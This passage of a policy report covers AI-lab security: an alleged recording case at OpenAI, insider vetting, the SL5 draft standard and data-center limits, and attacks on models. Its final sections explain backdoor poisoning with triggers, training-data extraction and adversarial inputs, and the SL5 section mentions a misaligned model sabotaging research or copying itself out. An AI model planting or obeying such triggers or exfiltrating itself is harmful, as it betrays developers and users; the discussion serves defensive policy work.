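| October 5 | Alfozan enters the room and looks behind the television; security staff find a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID | Prosecutors' allegation, with camera footage of the room |
| October 9 | The FBI arrests him | Court record |
| October 19 | Magistrate Judge Alex Tse orders him held as a flight risk | Court ruling |
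| November 24 | Tse allows his release on a $1 million bond | Court ruling |
| November 25 | Prosecutors ask the court to revoke the release | Court filing |

A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes the October 5 footage as showing Alfozan planting the recorder. That can't be right, because OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier. The footage supports the claim that he knew where it had been. KQED also reported that a hearing on the request to revoke his release was due on December 3.

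Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of intercepting conversations or trying to, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. They had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or spying for a foreign government.

Prosecutors have alleged much more than they charged. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), the November 25 motion describes dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government. It also describes AI-generated transcripts, which prosecutors say Alfozan sorted by date and content. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

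The alleged Saudi connection rests mostly on messages and travel. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) describes prosecutors' claim that an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting Alfozan over WhatsApp for a job on a Saudi AI project. He allegedly had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, three days after the arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, which Tse said looked like a "blank check".

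### What nobody has established

Nobody has shown in court that Alfozan planted the device, what the recordings were for, or that the Saudi government wanted them. If Alfozan did record his bosses, he might have done it for the Saudi royal who was courting him for a job, to impress a future employer, or for some private reason. His lawyer William Pernik called the allegations "wholly out of character".

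The judge became more skeptical as the case went on. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said on November 24, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reported that the defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of unregistered work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not finished. A day after losing, they wrote only that many of the recordings may contain trade secrets.

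OpenAI said in October that it had no indication "at this time" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement is consistent with the later allegations about Dropbox and photographs if the files were of some other kind. It is only partly reassuring, because executives in that room discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, and a good recording of such a meeting could show a rival which research directions are worth copying.

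### What might have helped at OpenAI

OpenAI says that after finding the recorder, it used its own models to work out where the device had come from. It put a camera in the room, which had none before, and referred the matter to the FBI. The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after the discovery.

If the allegation about dozens of recordings is true, though, the device may have been discovered late. OpenAI estimates that it was in place for about two days. Regular sweeps of sensitive rooms are the obvious measure, and they cost little compared with most of the defenses a lab would need against a foreign intelligence service. Checking behind the television would have been enough here. The chatbot prompts also mentioned the device's MAC address, which identifies a piece of network hardware, so a search for unfamiliar wireless signals might have found it too. Disabling the television's spare USB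 ports would have removed a convenient power supply.

Researchers consulted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can see. The clearest example is the productivity tool, which Alfozan allegedly asked for a list of the day's meetings in a particular room and for the places where outside partners usually met the company. He had no authority to enter the executive room. An assistant that can search everything in a company should refuse questions whose answers the employee couldn't look up directly. Repeated questions about where the executives will be are also worth flagging to security staff.

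Software that monitors copying can't detect a microphone, though it might have caught the alleged Dropbox uploads. Whether vetting would have helped is harder to judge. The alleged WhatsApp messages ran through 2025 and 2026, so some may predate Alfozan's hiring in July 2025, but a private employer can't read a job applicant's WhatsApp. An intelligence agency might have known that the royal was recruiting AI engineers. The vetting help in NSPM-11 could matter in such a case, although the deadline for setting up partnerships fell three days after OpenAI found the recorder. There is no public sign that any agency had warned the company about Alfozan.

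### Years of warnings

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the news. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

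Their main complaint was about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder used to offer some protection because a thief would have had trouble finding anything, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used workplace services.

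OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository doesn't hold the model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company was among the world's most targeted organizations and invested heavily in security. Widmann said its recent actions showed the program "doing its job".

The five sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check the details, but OpenAI's actions partly support their account. In August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. A company satisfied with its defenses would be unlikely to do that. OpenAI's reply does not contradict the claim that staff had complained for years, and both sides agree that the company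 has since restricted access to sensitive work.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, explained the delay by writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. That reason would apply to any lab, and IFP makes the same argument about competition.

The employees also could take their complaints only to the people who would have had to spend money and time on the fix. The Action Plan recommends helping developers guard against insiders but does not mention hearing from a developer's own staff, who may know more about its weak points than any agency does. A confidential line to the FBI or the NSA would help, though the company might worry that employees would use it to settle other disputes.

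### Hiring the spy-catchers

The companies have been building counterintelligence departments of their own. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarizes Financial Times reporting on what three of them have done:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of almost 24 years, its head of corporate security. It has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on its board.
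- Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.
- Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

In a filing before its November 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more such applicants. It warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

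These hires know how foreign services recruit, and the former officials among them know whom to call in Washington. But Mahairas had been in the job for 13 months when somebody hid a recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room. Experienced leaders can't do much about an open code repository until engineers spend months dividing it up. Meta's separate building is a more direct measure, but researchers who can't wander into each other's offices will share fewer ideas.

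### What the government did

Google and OpenAI each discovered the problem themselves, and the government's visible contribution in both cases was a criminal investigation. The FBI could do things a company can't, such as search a suspect's belongings and arrest him before he boarded a plane.

Officials used the OpenAI arrest to warn publicly that AI companies are targets. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, promised to protect American intellectual property from "foreign threats" and said the case showed why the president's new Super Intelligence Force mattered. FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". These statements and the September advisory on distillation were among the plainest such public warnings from security officials that autumn.

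Neither official offered companies any practical advice. Clayton also referred to foreign threats, although the charge does not allege that Alfozan acted for anyone else, and six weeks later Tse remarked on the lack of a spy story. Officials have good reason to talk about such a case, since one arrest probably gets more attention from executives than a dozen guidance documents. But if they present every case as foreign espionage before they can prove it, their mistakes will mostly harm foreign-born engineers.

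### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Labs can't do without foreign researchers, as IFP's point about AI doctorates showed. Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan a Saudi one, but if labs respond by watching foreigners more closely and these researchers come to feel like suspects, some will leave. A foreign government that wanted their knowledge would then get it legally.

In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a program to prosecute Chinese economic espionage. Several cases against academics collapsed, including one against an MIT professor. The department ended the program in February 2022, after critics said it treated researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. Four years later, prosecutors convicted Ding without the program, using his uploads and his pitches to investors as evidence.

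Defenders of closer vetting are right that foreign intelligence services do not choose their targets at random. A government can offer its own citizens jobs, appeal to their patriotism, or threaten their relatives at home. It has fewer ways to recruit or pressure an engineer who grew up in the United States.

Nationality is not a good way to find thieves, because almost everyone in the suspected group is innocent. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, half of them foreign-born, and five of the 4,000 would steal secrets, four of them foreign-born. (These figures are invented and favor the case for profiling.) Investigating every foreign-born employee means looking into 2,000 people to find four thieves, and it misses the fifth. Suppose also that 40 employees, including three of the thieves, have sent unusual material to personal accounts or hidden an outside job. Investigating those 40 finds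 three thieves and disturbs 37 innocent people instead of 1,996. This approach depends on thieves leaving traces, and Ding left many.

Citizenship is also a poor test. Edward Snowden was an American citizen with a clearance when he leaked classified documents. *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Pernik told the court Alfozan was a green-card holder a few weeks away from becoming a citizen. A citizens-only rule like the one Arnold's federal clearances imply would have kept him out in October but might have let him in by the end of the year.

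Blocking uploads to personal accounts, dividing up the code and sweeping the conference rooms would have been the most effective measures against Ding, and perhaps against the recorder. They apply to everyone in the building, regardless of nationality. Vetting is still useful for the few people who can copy the weights or enter the most sensitive rooms, as long as the company tells them what it checks and lets them contest mistakes.

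A lab could also treat the engineers whom foreign governments are most likely to approach as its best source of warnings. An engineer whose cousin in Shanghai has just been visited by an official, or who has received a suspiciously generous job offer, will report it only if doing so won't get them fired. OpenAI and Anthropic now employ former intelligence officers who know how to handle that conversation, and NSPM-11 would let the agencies help. Foreign-born engineers will have to trust both the labs and the agencies to support them.

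## High-security data centers and classified computing

The Google and OpenAI cases involved documents and conversations, but model weights are stored in data centers. The Action Plan covers data center security under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". It recommends new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The Defense Department, the Intelligence Community, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, would lead this work jointly, in collaboration with industry and federally funded research centers. The plan also recommends that agencies make more use of "classified compute environments", meaning computers approved for classified information.

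The AI Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces, states that AI is good at sifting raw intelligence, so agencies will probably give it some of their most sensitive secrets. The data centers where they deploy it must therefore withstand attacks by the most capable states. This is a sound reason to secure an intelligence agency's data centers, but, as IST objected when the plan came out, it doesn't cover the sites where companies train the models.

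A good standard could still help companies. A developer could use it as a blueprint for a new training site, and a contract or law could later require it. For that to work, the standard would have to be public and cover the training of models as well as their use.

### Five levels of security

Most of the debate about how secure such a site should be uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND. The scale defines each security level by the attackers it should stop.

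| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also describes a rough set of defenses for each security level. The Action Plan doesn't use this scale, but its phrase "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" corresponds to Security Level 5 (SL5).

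A later RAND report extends the scale to "algorithmic insights", its term for the methods behind a model. RAND lists 44 ways to attack these insights and finds them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and systems. But it thinks most frontier developers may already be taking the measures needed for the lower levels.

### The SL5 Task Force

The most detailed public description of SL5, the top level, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project linked to IST that began in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted American labs to have the option of deploying SL5 within three years. By March 2026, the task force had about 100 members on its technical side alone, including security engineers from frontier labs, and had published a first draft (version 0.1) of a standard.

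The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. It adds stricter instructions to some of those controls, so that an organization already using the catalog can see what it would have to change. An online version, updated on June 4, has 43 controls in 10 families. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom hardware. Most of the everyday controls will come in later versions.

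The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They spend years on the operation, have a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use access their government has built up over decades. The draft claims only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

The schedule is now slightly less ambitious. The draft allows labs six months to switch to SL5 once they decide to, up from IST's 2025 figure of one to three months. The target for making that option available is 2028 or 2029.

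The draft's acknowledgments list Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, with a caveat that they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Their inclusion suggests that the people who would have to follow the rules had a chance to object.

### What keeping out a state involves

The draft's basic measure is to put everything used to develop, train and internally run the protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Smaller zones inside that network, called "weight enclaves", hold the weights and the chips that use them. Only tested and cryptographically signed software may run in an enclave. Engineers can't open a session there to experiment, so they do that in the wider isolated network, where the rules are looser.

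The draft also relies on confidential computing, which Anthropic had asked for in 2025. It keeps the weights unreadable even to the machine's own operating system. Thiergart and colleagues found that the chips on sale were not good enough for SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs were not meant to resist an attacker with physical access. A thief might also combine several individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights.

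The draft calls for each chip to carry a secret identity key, installed at the factory, so that it can prove to other machines that it is genuine and running approved software. It also calls for protection against tampering during design and manufacture, since a backdoor in the silicon would bypass all other security measures. Chip companies need years to add such features, and a lab that waits until it needs them will have no influence over the design.

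The draft's building requirements borrow from the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, without windows if possible, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following them in. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off, which a spy can sometimes turn back into data. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. These rules would have ruled out discussing protected research in the OpenAI conference room, which had a television and a spare USB port.

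Staff are divided into five tiers by what they can access. Only top-tier staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and they must stay in pairs while inside. Two people must also approve operations on the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe the vetting as the strongest version of a government clearance that a private employer could feasibly run, and leave open whether it is enough.

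How to secure incoming data is another open question, even for a highly isolated network. A lab needs enormous amounts of outside data, and an attacker can plant text or code in it that will later corrupt a model. The draft requires the lab to hold all incoming data in a separate staging area and screen it, but by the draft's own account, the best available screening doesn't work against sophisticated attackers.

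The draft also treats the AI itself as a kind of insider threat, because a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the building. The draft has no measures specific to this threat yet, though many of the defenses against spies would also hinder such a model.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

One of the best and simplest ideas in the draft is to use hardware at the edge of each enclave to limit how many bits can leave per second. The limit holds even if a spy has defeated every other defense undetected.

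For a file of $W$ bytes and a limit of $B$ bits per second, the time a thief needs is

$$t = \frac{8W}{B}$$

since each byte has eight bits. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a good home connection, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, so a thief who started on Saturday morning would be finished before anyone came in on Monday. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 93 days.

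The table adds two things a spy might want. Its figures are based on an assumed 3,000 characters per page, four characters per token and one byte per character.

| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte of weights | 2,000 pages of plain text | Model answers in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | Half a second | 270 billion tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 48 seconds | 2.7 billion tokens |

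The stricter limit is a serious obstacle to stealing weights because the theft would take three months. That gives the security team time to notice, and the model will have lost some of its value by the end. The limit would not have stopped Ding, and it would not by itself stop distillation, because someone who filled the connection with a model's answers could collect billions of tokens in a day.

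A thief could also finish in less than 93 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, would cut the time to about 46 days. If the company kept copies in ten enclaves, each with its own 1-megabit connection, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in a little over nine days. The company therefore has to limit the combined transfer rate for all copies. A theft at full speed would be easier to notice because it would compete with legitimate traffic.

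The bigger limitation is that the method suits only models reserved for the lab's own staff. A model writing 50 tokens a second sends about 1,600 bits a second, so 1 megabit a second supports about 625 conversations at once. That could be plenty for a research group, particularly if the system sends out only final results, not intermediate reasoning, but it is far too few for a public chatbot with millions of users.

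Thiergart and colleagues accept this. The main use they have in mind is a lab close to automating its own AI research, where a model is more valuable running experiments in-house than serving customers. Their isolated network has no publicly accessible parts, but a company that sells a model has to put the same weights on servers outside that network, where customers can reach them. SL5 could therefore protect a model during training, a period that section 1513 of the defense act would mostly not cover, but much of that protection would end when the model launched unless the company sold a weaker version.

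### NIST's draft

Official work on the plan's standard started slowly. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide deck dated March 27, eight months after the plan, describes only planned work. The agency intended to hold a workshop, analyze where existing data-center standards fell short on AI, draft a baseline standard with "higher-security add-ons", and publish an overlay on its existing catalog. It promised to balance security against construction delays and "operational friction".

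The workshop took place online on July 22 and 23. NIST's event page, *Securing AI Data Center*, lists the organizers as NIST, CAISI and the Defense Department's high-performance computing program. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026). So three of the plan's four leads were visibly involved. The National Security Council does not appear on the agenda, though its staff normally work out of public view.

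The program also shows that much of the thinking came from outside government. Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, and a colleague from the task force presented a companion set of rules for secure buildings. A RAND researcher spoke about a standard for SL3. Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI presented a framework for the government's own standard.

Five days after the workshop began, NIST published a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and describes the threats to each.

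Some of the threats are common across the industry, such as tampered parts and flaws in firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine and can survive a complete reinstallation. Others are more specific to AI. For instance, when several customers share a data center, the customers, the model's owner and the operator all have reasons to distrust each other. The draft also covers distillation and insiders, which now include AI agents working inside a data center.

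The recommendations are sensible but too general to show an engineer how to build a data center that would keep out a foreign intelligence service. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to check every user and device continuously, log what people ask the models, use confidential computing, and require a human to approve critical actions. They mention that some high-security sites can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but they do not say what the limit should be or which sites need one.

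The draft also covers only the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate effort. The SL5 draft's most unusual requirements are in those areas.

NIST's draft covers data centers that train models as well as run them, and anyone outside government may follow it voluntarily. A developer could therefore apply the eventual guidelines to its own training cluster, which the plan's text does not cover.

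According to its own description and conclusion, the draft lays the groundwork for future guidelines, and established standards for AI data-center security are lacking. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, therefore overstates the case in saying that the draft "implements" the plan's call for new technical standards. Comments on the draft closed on September 25, and no final version had appeared by early December.

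### Whether the standard exists

As of December 2026, no public standard matches the plan's description. The SL5 draft addresses the kind of attacker the plan describes and is detailed enough, but it is a partial first version from a private group. NIST's document is official, but it is an analysis, not a standard. A classified standard may exist, since most of the plan's lead agencies routinely write nonpublic rules. Such a standard could protect the government's data centers but would be of little use to a developer without security clearances.

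Plenty of more general standards exist. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reviewed several of them for a data center with one owner that trains frontier models, and advised building on NIST's existing control baselines until a standard made for AI exists. This was the simplest case, and the think tank warned that the problem becomes "fractal" once one adds other hardware, shared ownership or serving customers.

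ETSI, a European standards organization, has published a specification with security requirements for the platforms that host AI, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. The specification deals with components, interfaces and services, so it can't replace rules on guarding buildings and vetting staff, but it does give builders requirements to follow.

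### Classified computing

The second recommendation is easier to satisfy, because any new secret computer system with AI on it counts as progress. The Wilson Center's audit mentioned one new system, a cloud for "Secret/Restricted Data" at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Restricted Data is the legal category for information about designing nuclear weapons and making the material for them. A cloud at this level lets weapons scientists share computing power they would otherwise have to install at each site. Its existence doesn't show how much AI runs on it.

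In May 2026 the Defense Department made agreements to run companies' models on classified networks. These agreements are closer to the plan's goal, since agencies can't use a commercial model on classified data until it is available on a network approved for that data. The government's copy should be much better guarded than the commercial one, but having another copy also gives thieves another target.

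The two June memorandums turned the plan's general goal into tasks with deadlines. In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, the White House gave its science adviser and budget director 90 days, until September 3, to write a roadmap for giving the defense and intelligence agencies enough advanced computing power. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing AI in national security work. The memorandum doesn't define "appropriate" or require anyone to publish the roadmap, and the facilities depend on funding from Congress.

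Another clause calls for the agencies to start exchanging AI data and models across separate secure networks by October 3. This would help analysts, because they could use models that other agencies have adapted. But keeping networks apart is one of the main ways to limit what a single spy can take, so the agencies will need to restrict who can copy models between networks.

On June 12, a week after NSPM-11, Trump signed a memorandum on "national security systems", the category of military, intelligence and classified computers that section 1513 uses as its benchmark. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes NIST's standards the minimum for all such systems unless an interagency committee decides otherwise.

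NIST's draft SP 800-239 carries the usual notice that NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems without approval from the officials in charge of them. NSPM-12 arguably gives that approval in advance. If NIST finishes a real standard for AI data centers, classified ones would have to meet it by default, while AI companies could still ignore it at their training sites.

NSPM-12 also provides enforcement powers that the Action Plan lacks. The committee can order an agency to fix a system, and the NSA's director can issue emergency directives, including for systems that others run on an agency's behalf. The National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) notes that the framework therefore covers contractors. For example, a cloud company that operates a secret network for the Pentagon could receive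 an urgent instruction through the Pentagon about a threat to that network.

The memorandum also called for a report by September 10 on providing civilian agencies with cloud computing at every classification level from Secret upward, and directed the drafters to coordinate it with the NSPM-11 roadmap. This matters for AI because departments such as State, Commerce and Energy also handle secrets, and a small office can't build its own classified AI data center.

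### Cost and delay

People who have studied SL5 disagree about whether a company could reach it alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private firms can provide, including counterintelligence support and isolated facilities at secure locations. The SL5 Task Force thinks a lab could do most of the work itself and would need the government mainly for vetting. But the task force's own draft partly supports the more pessimistic view, because it notes that a Pentagon-backed program for making trustworthy chips and the NSA's best encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. The task force would like labs to have access to both.

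*AI Security Priorities* also makes a market-failure argument similar to IFP's, and adds that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the one before. This suggests that voluntary action will work best at the lower levels. Companies have strong reasons to keep out criminals and dishonest employees, so a published standard for SL3 might spread quickly without a mandate. Somebody else would probably have to pay for the step to SL5.

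Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, which could catch up immediately by stealing the weights. If perfect security delayed the developer by one month, it would keep a five-month lead. Without that security, it would keep the full six months only if nobody stole the weights. The security therefore preserves more of the lead on average if the chance of theft without it is above one in six. If the security delayed the developer by three months, the chance would have to be above one in two. The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to others, for example in the hands of hackers, which would justify a longer delay than the developer would choose.

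The largest delays might come from the SL5 draft's ban on direct network connections between enclaves. A big training run uses many thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates, and companies increasingly spread the chips over several sites because no single site has enough power. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which joins distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables. Under the SL5 draft, anything above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks. At 1 megabit a second, sending a single terabyte of updates would take 93 days, the same time as stealing the weights.

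Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might train separately and synchronize once a day by courier, but they call this speculative. They also ask whether strong enough encryption could make long-distance connections safe. If it can't, a company that wants SL5 has to find one place with enough electricity for the whole training run. Few companies would accept this limit while their competitors were free to use several sites.

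Waiting for a perfect standard also carries a risk, because a company can't easily add a shielded shell to a building full of running computers, though it can change its software in a week. The data centers that companies are now designing will still be in use when the SL5 option is supposed to be ready. If NIST takes another two years to advise on walls, doors and staff, most of them will be built without that advice.

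The task force proposes that labs prepare for SL5 now but activate it later. A lab would choose suitable sites, build the secure rooms and order the right chips now, and accept the isolation and escorts only when the threat or the model justified them. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, goes further and calls for a national effort to reach the top level. The more gradual approach seems better for most companies. Preparing early costs money, but that is a much smaller problem than needing SL5 and finding that the facilities could take years to build.

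The limit on outgoing data could be introduced before any of this. A training cluster has to send out progress reports and test results, but these are tiny compared with the weights, so a strict limit would hardly slow research as long as the company trained at one site. NIST could recommend a specific figure in the final version of SP 800-239, and the Pentagon could ask for one in its contracts.

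## Secure-by-design AI for defense and intelligence use

A well-guarded data center can still run a model that someone corrupted before it arrived there. The Action Plan addresses this risk under the heading "Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications". In AGORA's copy, the passage warns that malicious inputs can undermine AI systems and makes the government responsible for protecting the systems it relies on, "particularly for national security applications".

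The passage recommends that the Defense Department keep refining its frameworks and toolkits for "Responsible AI" and generative AI, and that the Director of National Intelligence publish a standard on AI assurance. Both recommendations protect the government as a user of AI. The companies that make the models benefit only if demands from government customers lead them to build better products. Neither recommendation does much for a civilian agency such as the tax service, although R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* described the passage as promoting secure AI "across the U.S. government".

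The plan never defines "secure by design", but it comes closest in its passage on critical infrastructure, which calls for AI systems that can detect changes in their own performance and alert people to possible attacks. CyberScoop traced the idea to a CISA campaign under the Biden administration, in which technology companies agreed to shared security principles. Critics of that campaign thought voluntary commitments amounted to a "pinky promise".

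### Three ways to attack a model

The plan calls data poisoning and privacy attacks "adversarial inputs". Researchers usually reserve that term for a third kind of attack, which the plan mentions elsewhere.

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. An attacker might edit web pages that a developer is likely to collect, or bribe a contractor who writes training examples. The hardest version to detect creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker wants.

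A privacy attack recovers training data from a model. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce text it had memorized, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat one word forever. A milder attack reveals whether a particular document was in the training data. Even that could hurt an intelligence agency. If a foreign government learned that an American model had been trained on one of its secret cables, it would know that the cable had leaked.

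An adversarial input makes a model err while it is in use, without any tampering with its training. Suppose a very simple image classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the total by

$$\Delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

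by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening the others. With a million pixels, an average weight of 0.001 (ignoring signs) and a change of 1% of full brightness, the total falls by 10. A person would hardly notice the change, but it could turn a confident "tank" into "no tank". Real image models are far more complicated, but similar methods work on many of them. With chatbots, the attacker can instead hide instructions in a document that the model will read.

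### How little poison it takes

Some of the best evidence on poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to otherwise ordinary text. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of a genuine document, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

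They measured gibberish by its perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the t-th token given the tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough.

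| Model size (parameters) | Approximate training data | Share of data in 250 poisoned documents | Backdoor worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | Yes |

Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, that would be about 155,000 poisoned documents. If 250 are enough, an attacker could write them with a short script and would mainly have to get them into the data.

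Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Defense and intelligence agencies may fine-tune commercial models on their own data, and a disloyal employee or contractor who could add examples to that data would not need to control much of it.

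The study has important limits. Its largest model was far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, and producing gibberish is one of the simplest behaviors to teach a model. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Developers can also filter their training data, which the experiments did not simulate.

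Even the gibberish attack could be useful in a war. A foreign intelligence service could put the trigger in messages it expected American analysts to intercept and give to a model. The model would pass its ordinary tests but fail on those messages.

### The Pentagon's Responsible AI program

The Defense Department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which it calls "Responsible AI," was well established before the Action Plan. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and set out 64 tasks to carry them out in 2022. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced a toolkit in November 2023 to help project teams find and reduce risks. The plan calls for the department to "continue to refine" such material, a requirement that almost any update would meet.

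Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the auditor's findings, reports that the council coordinating the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, which was another item in the plan's recommendation. The council resumed meeting the month after the plan came out, possibly by coincidence, but still had no charter in October 2026.

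The CDAO had filled only three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials told the auditor they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks from 2022 were still incomplete. The department agreed with the auditor's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

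Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy redefined "Responsible AI." GAO says the strategy "clarified" that the department should use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also made "objectivity" a main criterion for buying models. Defense One covered the strategy under the headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

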